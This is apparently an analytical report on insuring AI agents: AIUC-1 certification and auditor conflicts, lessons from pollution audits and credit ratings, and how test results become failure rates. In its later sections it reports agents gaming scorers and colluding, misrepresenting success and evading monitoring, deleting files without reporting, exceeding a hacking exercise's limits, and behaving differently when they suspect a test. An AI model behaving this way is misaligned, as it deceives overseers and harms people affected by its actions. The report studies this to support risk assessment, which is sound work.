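Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. Zeltser also recommends looking closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because documents alone can satisfy requirements there. Mindgard disputes this for safety, and the January version of the standard does require outside tests for harmful outputs. Both may be right about different requirements within the safety domain.

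### Who does what

AIUC has more roles than any single organisation has under ISO 42001 or SOC 2, the accountants' report on a company's controls.

| Task | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | AIUC, with outside contributors | ISO and IEC | AICPA |
| Helps the company prepare | AIUC | The company's own staff or a separate consultant | The company's own staff or a separate consultant |
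| Tests the agent | AIUC | The company | Outside its usual scope |
| Examines the evidence | Schellman, BSI, Sensiba and others | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm |
| Approves the examiner | AIUC | A national accreditation body | State licensing boards, with peer review |
| Issues the result | AIUC | The certification body | The accounting firm |
| Sells related insurance | AIUC, on behalf of insurers | No one in the scheme | No one in the scheme |

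Sources differ slightly on who does the testing. Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for it, while Schellman and Zeltser both say AIUC is. Schellman does the audits, so its account is probably more accurate. It also fits BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, in which the British certification company offers only the "Operational Controls Audit", covering governance, policies, processes and controls. BSI's name beside an AIUC-1 certificate therefore does not mean that BSI tested whether the agent could be tricked into, for example, paying a refund.

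ISO 42001 certifiers are accountable to a party outside the scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage procedure in which the certifier first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

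An accreditation body decides whether a certifier is competent. In the United States, this is usually ANAB, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how Schellman worked from early February to late September to earn its accreditation, partly by auditing organisations while ANAB observed. ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. BSI is accredited by ANAB and by the Dutch and British accreditation bodies.

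Two further standards govern certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all certifiers of management systems and forbids them from consulting on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. ANAB had accredited its first such certifier ten months earlier, so the earliest certifiers were accredited before the standard was published.

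The ISO rules would bar AIUC from its current role, because it helps vendors close their gaps and then tests and certifies the result. Schellman follows the rules' separation of consulting from certification, describing itself as an assessor only, with no consulting and no conflicts of interest. The claim about consulting is fair, but Schellman still depends on the vendor's fee and on AIUC's permission to do the work.

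AIUC decides which auditors to accredit, and its accreditation has at least two grades. Sensiba first received provisional accreditation, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. An auditor who thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to criticise the organisation that accredits it. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues recommend that advisory bodies and risk modellers build accreditation programmes for auditors. If an outside body ran the programme for AIUC-1, auditors would be freer to criticise the tests.

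### What the accountants add

In October, the AICPA and AIUC launched a package of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, which brings in the accounting profession and its established rules on independence. Only licensed accounting firms may sign SOC 2 reports. The profession's rules bar these firms from holding financial interests in the clients they examine, and other accountants periodically review their work.

Those rules cover only the SOC 2 half. They would apply to an accountant examining the database behind the refund agent, but not to AIUC when it tests the agent or sells the vendor a policy. The AICPA now also has an interest in AIUC-1's success, because its members can earn fees from the combined work.

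SOC 2 and AIUC-1 share a weakness. Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses the auditor in both, and that firms competing for repeat business have promised "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports. The SOC 2 criteria are also under revision, and O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reported that the AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. An underwriter comparing combined reports over the next few years will have to track changes to both SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

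### The objection to AIUC's combined roles

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more companies want certificates, so it has a reason to write requirements that they can meet. It has also helped the vendor prepare for the tests, so a failure would reflect partly on its own work, and it would lose an insurance customer.

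Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. AIUC apparently welcomes part of the comparison. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Rune Kvist, describes AIUC-1 as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business corrects the problem, because AIUC would suffer if certified agents caused losses. At its launch, AIUC similarly told Reinsurance News that tying the price and availability of cover to audit results aligns the incentives of builders, buyers and insurers. A rating agency loses nothing directly when a bond defaults, but if AIUC had to pay for a refund agent's data leak, it would have a good reason to look for the weakness beforehand.

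But AIUC does not pay most of the claim. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that AIUC is a Lloyd's coverholder, a firm authorised to sell policies for an insurer in the Lloyd's market. The insurer Beazley issues AIUC's policies and owes the claims. AgentInsured, a site that promotes its own certification, describes a similar arrangement between the coverholder Armilla and the insurer Chaucer. Even if Armilla went out of business, the risk would stay with the Lloyd's syndicate, the group of investors whose capital backs the policy.

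Mindgard, which sells tests and could gain from doubts about AIUC's tests, gives the fullest description of AIUC's financial stake. It understands that AIUC designs the programme, sets the price and keeps a commission on each premium. AIUC may also receive a contingent commission, which is larger when claims are low. If so, a single loss would affect AIUC mainly by reducing that commission.

An example with invented terms shows how small this stake could be. Suppose AIUC sells the refund agent's policy for the $150,000 premium calculated earlier. It keeps a 20 percent commission and receives 20 percent of whatever is left after the commission and any claims. In a year without claims, AIUC earns $30,000 in commission and a $24,000 share of the profit, and the insurer keeps $96,000. If the $600,000 data leak happens, AIUC keeps its commission but loses the $24,000, which is 4 percent of the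 cost of the leak. The insurer goes from a gain of $96,000 to a loss of $480,000.

AIUC faces a larger threat in the longer term, because Beazley could lower its limits, demand better tests or end the arrangement. This would badly hurt a young company that depends on insurers' capital. But an insurer needs enough policies to notice a problem. If fifty certified agents each had a one in two chance of a leak in a year, instead of the expected one in ten, Beazley would see about 25 leaks instead of five, and the problem would be obvious. With three policies, it could see none in either case. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial", so any such correction may take years.

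AIUC's reply also does not apply to certificates held by companies that never buy its insurance. If another insurer covers a certified refund agent, that insurer pays for the leak and AIUC loses only some reputation. AIUC might know from its tests which certified agents are the worst, and leave them to be insured by competitors who see only the certificate. There is no evidence that it does this, but an insurer relying on a rival's certificate should ask for the test results behind it.

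The insurance therefore gives AIUC some reason to be strict, more than a certifier with no insurance business has. How strong this incentive is depends on the commission terms, how many certified companies also buy the cover, and how closely Beazley checks the work. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing these terms or by taking a fixed share of each claim.

### What happened when companies chose their own auditors

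Other industries have had similar arrangements for decades. The Indian state of Gujarat, for example, required polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

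For these factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of from the factory, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other factories continued as before.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same year were more honest under the new ones. Their competence had not changed, so the difference must have come from the incentives.

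Factories under the new auditing rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. This is encouraging for insurers, who want fewer losses as well as better information. But the trial tested the new rules together, so it cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

The results apply only partly to agents, because an agent's failure rate depends on which conversations the testers choose, whereas a factory's emissions have a true value that a second engineer can measure. An insurer could still have a second laboratory rerun a random sample of AIUC's tests on the same version of the refund agent, which might cost less than sending engineers to a factory. The insurer could also pay for the tests from a common fund and assign the testers itself.

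Reputation had some value for auditors in Gujarat under the old rules, but not enough to keep the average audit honest. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion paper by Duflo and colleagues, found that some auditors did good work. Factories that used them seemed to receive fewer costly penalties, and the good auditors appeared to earn somewhat more, although the estimates were imprecise.

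### Website seals and credit ratings

Website seals are a closer precedent for agent certificates because they were also voluntary. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites that held a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other popular websites. He judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. He found that 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others.

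Edelman's explanation was adverse selection. An unknown site with something to hide gained more from a seal than a famous retailer did, and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep such sites out. The comparison does not show that the seal made any site worse. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for a wider range of bad behaviour, so a site could have met TRUSTe's rules and still sent spam. Similarly, an AI agent could meet every data protection requirement and still make false promises.

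Sites that held a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more likely than average to be trustworthy. The Bureau was more selective than TRUSTe and slower to admit new members, which Edelman thought explained the difference. An agent certificate might avoid TRUSTe's problem if careless vendors found it hard to get.

TRUSTe also promised to check the sites it certified every year. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The seals had stayed on the sites, so visitors could not tell whether a check had been skipped. AIUC could guard against the same suspicion by publishing the date and outcome of each quarterly test.

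The credit rating agencies had far more money at stake. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Of those it rated triple-A in 2006, 83 percent were later downgraded. Not all of the downgrades were due to who paid the agencies. Their models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake an honest agency could have made.

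Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found evidence that a leading rating agency's judgement had favoured issuers. In a sample of 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that bundle many loans together, the agency had often approved a larger triple-A portion than its own model supported. CDOs with larger adjustments to the model's result were later downgraded more severely, so the adjustments had not added useful information.

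An older change in the ratings business gives a cleaner test of whether ratings depend on who pays. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Until 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's charged investors, and Moody's ratings were higher on average. When Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's, although the bonds had not become less risky. The increase was mainly for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

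The US nearly adopted a remedy like Gujarat's for credit ratings. In 2010, the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that issuers could no longer choose the agency offering the best rating. The final law required a study instead, and regulators never introduced the scheme.

Agent auditors face the same temptation to please clients, on a smaller scale. Schellman reports that the software company UiPath chose it for an AIUC-1 audit partly because of their long-standing relationship. A familiar auditor understands the client's systems and can work faster, but it also has other fees to lose if it disappoints the client. No one has yet published repeat checks of AIUC-1 audits that would show whether this affects the results.

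### Other ways to arrange access and publication

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models have recently tried different arrangements for outside review. These reviews cover the safety of the models and of the companies that build them, a much broader subject than how an agent handles one shop's refunds. The arrangements are still a useful comparison because they address how much outsiders can see and who decides what gets published, both of which matter to underwriters.

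AVERI is a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, and four of its members co-wrote Trout and colleagues' report. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, with enough access to detect deliberate deception. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for advanced developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

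A grade on an agent's certificate, similar to those on AVERI's scale, would help an underwriter. The underwriter should have less confidence in an auditor who has read only documents the vendor selected than in one who could search every log of a refund agent's payments. AIUC-1 would probably rank near the bottom of AVERI's scale, since its auditors work mainly from evidence the vendor supplies and its testing is periodic.

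In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

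OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

These assessors can look for problems that the company did not think to mention, which is difficult for an auditor working through a list of requirements. However, the AI company helps decide the scope of their work and can decline to renew the agreement, whereas a bank cannot send its government examiners away. Neither arrangement produces a pass or fail that an insurer could attach to a policy, and few vendors of refund agents could accommodate six resident experts.

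The publication rights would be easier to copy. Under AIUC-1, a vendor can announce its certificate and keep the test results private, as Lovable's and KPMG's announcements show. An insurer could require, as a condition of cover, that the tester send the full results directly to the underwriter, including first attempts and failed retests, with only trade secrets and customers' data removed. This would stop the vendor from choosing which results the underwriter sees, although the vendor would still choose the auditor.

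## Can test results be turned into a failure rate?

Suppose the underwriter obtains the refund agent's full test results. The underwriter must then convert failures per thousand tests into failures per million conversations. This is possible only with some kinds of test, and only if the testers ran enough of them on conversations like the shop's.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What testers might do with the refund agent | What an insurer can learn |
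|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run the underlying model through a fixed set of tasks that other models have also attempted | Whether one model does better than another |
| Performance evaluation | Send the agent questions in the proportions that customers ask them | How often it fails in ordinary use |
| Red teaming | Try every trick they know to extract a refund | How large a loss an attacker could cause |
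| Chaos test, or fault injection | Make the payment system report an error after it has paid | Whether one fault leads to others |

Trout and colleagues want insurers to carry out or require the last three, with chaos tests where they apply. Of the four, only a performance evaluation estimates frequency directly. A red teamer who gets the agent to pay out $10,000 has shown that such a loss is possible, though a better attacker might find a worse one. One success after a week of trying also gives little idea of how many customers would manage the same thing.

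Chaos tests are most useful for faults that repeat. An agent that receives a payment error might issue the refund again, and keep issuing it until someone notices. A tester who causes the error on purpose can find this fault in minutes, while an ordinary evaluation might never include the error.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents that could cheat by gaming an automated check instead of doing the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat was only a partial remedy, since 34 percent of agents cheated after the rejection. An insurer could use such results to judge how far a fault might spread among one deployer's agents,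 but would still need to know how often the first fault occurs in real work.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers hold 5,000 realistic conversations with the refund agent and find no false promises. The true rate is unlikely to be zero, so the underwriter wants to know how high it could be. If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of conversations and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. At any higher rate, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

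Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.06 percent, or 600 false promises in a million conversations. The earlier example assumed 100 in a million, so this test result is compatible with a rate six times as high.

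The table shows how many clean tests would be needed to rule out failure rates higher than those in the example. The cost of 10 cents per test is invented.

| Failure | Assumed number per million conversations | Clean tests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | 100 | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| Unauthorised payment | 40 | 75,000 | $7,500 |
| Data leak | 0.1 | 30 million | $3 million |

The first two are affordable. The third, for leaks, would cost twenty times the policy's $150,000 premium, and leaks made up most of the expected loss. Simulating ordinary conversations is therefore an impractical way to price leaks, so an underwriter has to work from the number of attacks and their chance of success instead.

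The underwriter's best guess would be lower than the upper bound. Someone who thought every failure rate equally likely before testing would expect a rate of about 1 in 5,000 after 5,000 tests without a failure, or 200 false promises in a million conversations. Results from similar agents would give a better starting point than that crude assumption. Still, the gap between 200 and the upper bound of 600 is a reasonable indication of the insurer's uncertainty, and the insurer would charge for some of it through the loading.

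Test results that include a few failures are in one way easier to use than results with none, because the confidence interval for the failure rate has a lower end above zero. Five failures in 5,000 independent tests give an estimate of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.23 percent. That is still a wide range for setting a price.

### When 5,000 tests are worth a hundred

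The rule of three assumes that each test gives fresh information. Suppose the 5,000 conversations are really 100 scenarios, each reworded 50 times. An agent that correctly refuses a refund for a worn coat will probably refuse again when the customer adds "please". The standard correction from survey statistics gives an *effective sample size*:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike the results are within a scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

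| Similarity of results (*ρ*) | Effective sample | Upper bound, failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 600 |
| 0.1 | about 850 | about 3,500 |
| 0.5 | about 200 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 30,000 |

Even mild similarity between tests makes the bound almost six times worse. Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from a clean result, because every test came out the same way, but they could estimate it from an earlier version of the agent that failed some tests. AIUC's test library includes many similar variants of its tests, so an underwriter should ask for the number of distinct scenarios as well as the total number of tests.

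Test runs can also stop being independent when agents communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, so their results should not be counted as 1,200 independent trials.

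Scorers make mistakes too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases. NIST likewise describes its counts of cheating as detections by its current tool, not as absolute rates. If a scorer catches only 80 percent of false promises, the upper bound after a clean run rises from 3/*n* to 3/(0.8*n*), or from 600 to 750 in a million. Checking a few hundred transcripts by hand would give the underwriter a rough estimate of this correction.

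### Attack success rates

Red-teaming contests produce precise percentages, but these are not failure rates. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, which sells private safety evaluations to AI developers, includes the results of a contest held in November 2026. In it, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant model to 11.4 percent for the least resistant.

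To estimate how many attackers will succeed, a shop needs to know how many there are and how persistent they are. It cannot multiply 2.8 percent by its million conversations, because nearly all its customers are honest. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes *k* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. At 2.8 percent per attempt, this is 51 percent after 25 attempts and 94 percent after 100. If twenty attackers each tried once a year, an average of about 0.6 would succeed, but if each tried 25 times, about ten would succeed at least once.

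The formula leaves out learning. A real attacker studies each refusal and changes the next message. Once somebody posts a message that works, thousands of people can copy it, and nearly every attempt may succeed until the vendor blocks it. Effort also depends on the reward. If refunds are capped at $100, many attackers will give up after a few tries, while contestants chasing a prize keep going. Skill varies too, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 people in the November contest broke any model.

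Published success rates may be based on different ways of counting attempts. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in an earlier contest, or about 3.4 percent. The paper on the contest by Zou, Lin and colleagues, from Gray Swan and UK AISI, counts violations of the agents' rules, such as unauthorised access to data, across 44 realistic scenarios. A summary by Towards AI gives success rates of 7.0 to 17.1 percent for the contest's four categories and adds that nearly all the agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts. The two sets of figures must have different denominators, because the four categories cannot all have rates above the overall rate. An underwriter who used the wrong figure in the formula could be wrong by a factor of two to five.

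At best, the contest can supply *s*. The number of attackers has to come from another source, such as the shop's fraud records or logs of suspicious messages.

### Adjusting for the shop's own customers

An agent's average score also depends on which conversations the testers chose. If they report results separately for each type of conversation, the underwriter can replace the testers' proportions with the deployer's. The expected failure rate is then the sum, over all the types, of each type's share of the deployer's conversations times its failure rate in the tests. In this invented example, a clothing shop and a travel agency use the same agent:

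| Type of conversation | Failure rate in tests | Share at clothing shop | Share at travel agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order or booking? | 0.02% | 80% | 40% |
| What is the refund policy? | 0.1% | 18% | 30% |
| Disputed refund | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| **Expected failures per million conversations** | | **540** | **3,380** |

The travel agency can expect about six times as many failures as the clothing shop. If the testers had held equal numbers of each type of conversation and published only the average failure rate, 0.37 percent, an insurer would have overestimated the clothing shop's failures about sevenfold.

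The rule of three now applies to each row separately. If the testers had run 300 disputed refunds and seen no failures, the upper bound on that row's failure rate would be 1 percent. That would allow up to 3,000 such failures per million conversations at the travel agency but only 200 at the clothing shop. The travel agency's insurer should therefore pay for more tests of disputed refunds before paying for any other tests.

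A deployer can take its proportions from the agent's logs or, before launch, from the questions its human staff have answered. These proportions won't stay fixed, since an airline strike could double the travel agency's disputed refunds in a day. Weighting also can't account for a type of conversation the testers never thought of.

### Recent measurements

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026, and one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

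Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, roughly what 140 independent runs would give. The interval is narrow enough to distinguish Opus 5.5 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not from models with similar scores.

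These figures would help a vendor choose a model for its refund agent, and an underwriter might reasonably question a vendor that chose one near the bottom. They are not failure rates for the agent, which has its own prompt, tools and payment limits. The ranking also depends on which fault is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injections in material the agent reads, so a shop that worries mainly about data leaks might prefer a model that did worse on cheating. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so an underwriter could give more weight to those that resemble the insured work. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which protects the scores but makes it harder to judge how closely the tests resemble that work.

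Repeating each variant helps distinguish agents that have the same average but behave very differently. Suppose two agents each handle 90 percent of test conversations correctly. The first has a 10 percent chance of failing in any conversation, so it gets a given scenario right five times out of five only 59 percent of the time. The second always fails on a tenth of the scenarios and never on the rest. It would give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks a certain question, but the vendor could find and fix the fault more easily. Trout and colleagues note that consistency has improved more slowly than capability, so a newer model with a better average may not be much more predictable.

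Measurements from real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents' behaviour. About 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 percent a severe case of evading monitoring. For example, agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. If the sessions are independent, the sampling error on each rate is about 0.3 percentage points. The harder problem for an insurer is that "severe" describes the agent's behaviour, and many of these sessions may have caused no financial loss.

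Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody knows how many sessions went well, so the complaints can't be turned into a failure rate. They could give an underwriter ideas for scenarios to test.

Even with good records, the choice of denominator can change a rate greatly. In *Every Model Cheats*, written for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful ones. Kouremetis found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs under the basic prompt. That is 15.4 percent of all runs, because models passed 41.5 percent of the time and passed honestly 26.1 percent of the time. On a different measure, the strictest prompt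 reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although it made four models cheat more. If a warning can change the rate this much, a test of the refund agent is good evidence only if it uses the exact prompt the shop will use.

Estimating the rate of a very rare event takes a very large number of records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems. The search found four, or one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have had internet access found three of the four, or one in 47,000. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, whose configuration error had connected the models to the internet, so an insurer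 should probably treat them as four results of one cause.

### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work, but a language model sometimes notices that a conversation looks artificial. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by tempting it to do something wrong.

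The model may have considered the possibility that it was being tested and then done what it would have done anyway, so this does not mean that 96 percent of the results were false. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. An underwriter would need to know both to adjust a price.

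In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

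The effect can also go the other way. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the earlier model Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. They recommend that testers still count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Insurers should too, because a refund agent that mistakes a real customer for a test could make a real payment. However, insurers can't use 9 in 43 as a failure rate. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent, and the testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic includes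 in its general-release models.

The refund agent's ability to recognise tests should affect results for some losses more than others. A model that suspects a test can avoid cheating or making an unauthorised payment, but if it has misremembered a returns policy, the suspicion helps only if it leads the model to check its answer more carefully. Tests of false promises should therefore be more reliable than tests of misconduct. If the ratio in peralice's experiment applied to unauthorised payments, a test rate of 40 per million conversations would correspond to nearly 200 per million at work. Nobody has shown that the ratio applies there, so multiplying every result by five would be a guess.

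It is better to measure how differently the agent being assessed behaves in tests and in real use. Testers could replay real customers' messages, with personal details removed, and compare the results with those from scenarios they wrote themselves. They could also run the same scenarios with and without a line announcing a test. Similar failure rates with and without the line would be mildly reassuring, but the model may have detected the test both times.

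### Gallagher Re's objection

Gallagher Re, which is paid to arrange reinsurance for insurers, argued in June 2026 that current evaluations are unfit for underwriting. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) gives the title of the firm's report as *Anthropic's Fourth Way*. Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, said that benchmarks indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers care about how it fails and how often (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

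Many benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer separate good risks from bad ones. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites Gallagher Re's examples of models scoring about 95 percent on a science test and 98 percent on a programming test. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Gallagher Re adds that training towards the same few tests may make models more alike, and that the tests do not measure whether many policyholders' agents would fail together. It also argues that the range of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so no fixed set of safeguards can cover it.

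Its second complaint is about access. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted partners because of the model's hacking abilities. UK AISI tested it and published findings, but most insurers and independent testers could not test it. Pocock argues that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". Insurers would then add a loading for the uncertainty, which usually means higher premiums or narrower cover.

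A month later, Trout and colleagues made the opposite argument, in favor of tests. Trout's company sells certification and insurance. They propose using performance evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial" data, much as cyber insurers use penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack a client's systems. These scores describe the insured agent as it is now, whereas claims data lag behind the technology.

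Most of Gallagher Re's criticism is of benchmarks, and the tests it recommends instead are close to what Trout and colleagues want: realistic inputs, deliberate attacks and repeated testing as models change. Running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance, so the price of testing need not be an obstacle for a sizeable policy. The objection that agents can receive infinitely many inputs is correct, but it would also apply to motor insurance. Drivers meet endless situations too, and insurers manage because the common ones account for most of the claims. Nobody yet knows whether common situations would also account for most claims involving agents.

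The point about restricted models matters most for cyber insurers, whose policyholders may face attackers with tools the insurer has never seen. It matters less for the refund agent, because an underwriter can test the finished agent by talking to it, without access to the model's inner workings. A vendor with permission to use a restricted model could also, in principle, run the insurer's tests itself. The insurer would then have to trust the vendor to run them honestly, unless the model's developer let an outsider watch.

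Trout and colleagues are right that tests can be more specific and more current than claims, but claims have the advantage of reflecting actual losses. An insurer that wants to know how well its tests predict claims will have to save each agent's scores and the version tested when it sells the policy, then compare the scores with what it later pays.

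## How can a technical control be translated into expected loss?

An underwriter who knows how often the refund agent fails still has to work out what a control is worth in dollars. A failure is a wrong action by the agent, such as approving a refund that the shop's policy rules out. It becomes an incident if it takes effect before anyone corrects it. Some incidents do harm, and the insurer pays for part of that harm. A control that prevents failures or incidents lowers the insurer's costs only if some of them would have caused harm that the insurer pays for.

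| Link | What the underwriter has to find out | Evidence | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control to failure | What share of failures does the control stop? | The same tests with the control on and off | The vendor or an outside laboratory |
| Failure to incident | How many failures take effect before someone reverses them? | Action logs, cancelled payments, corrected messages | The deployer |
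| Incident to harm | What does an incident cost? | Refund records, legal bills, the cost of similar mistakes by employees | The deployer's accountants, or insurers with older claims |
| Harm to claimable loss | How much of the harm does the insurer pay for? | Policy wording, deductible, limit, claims files | The insurer or broker |

The expected claimable loss is then the product of five numbers:

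exposure × failure rate without the control × share of failures the control misses × share of those that become incidents × average payment per incident

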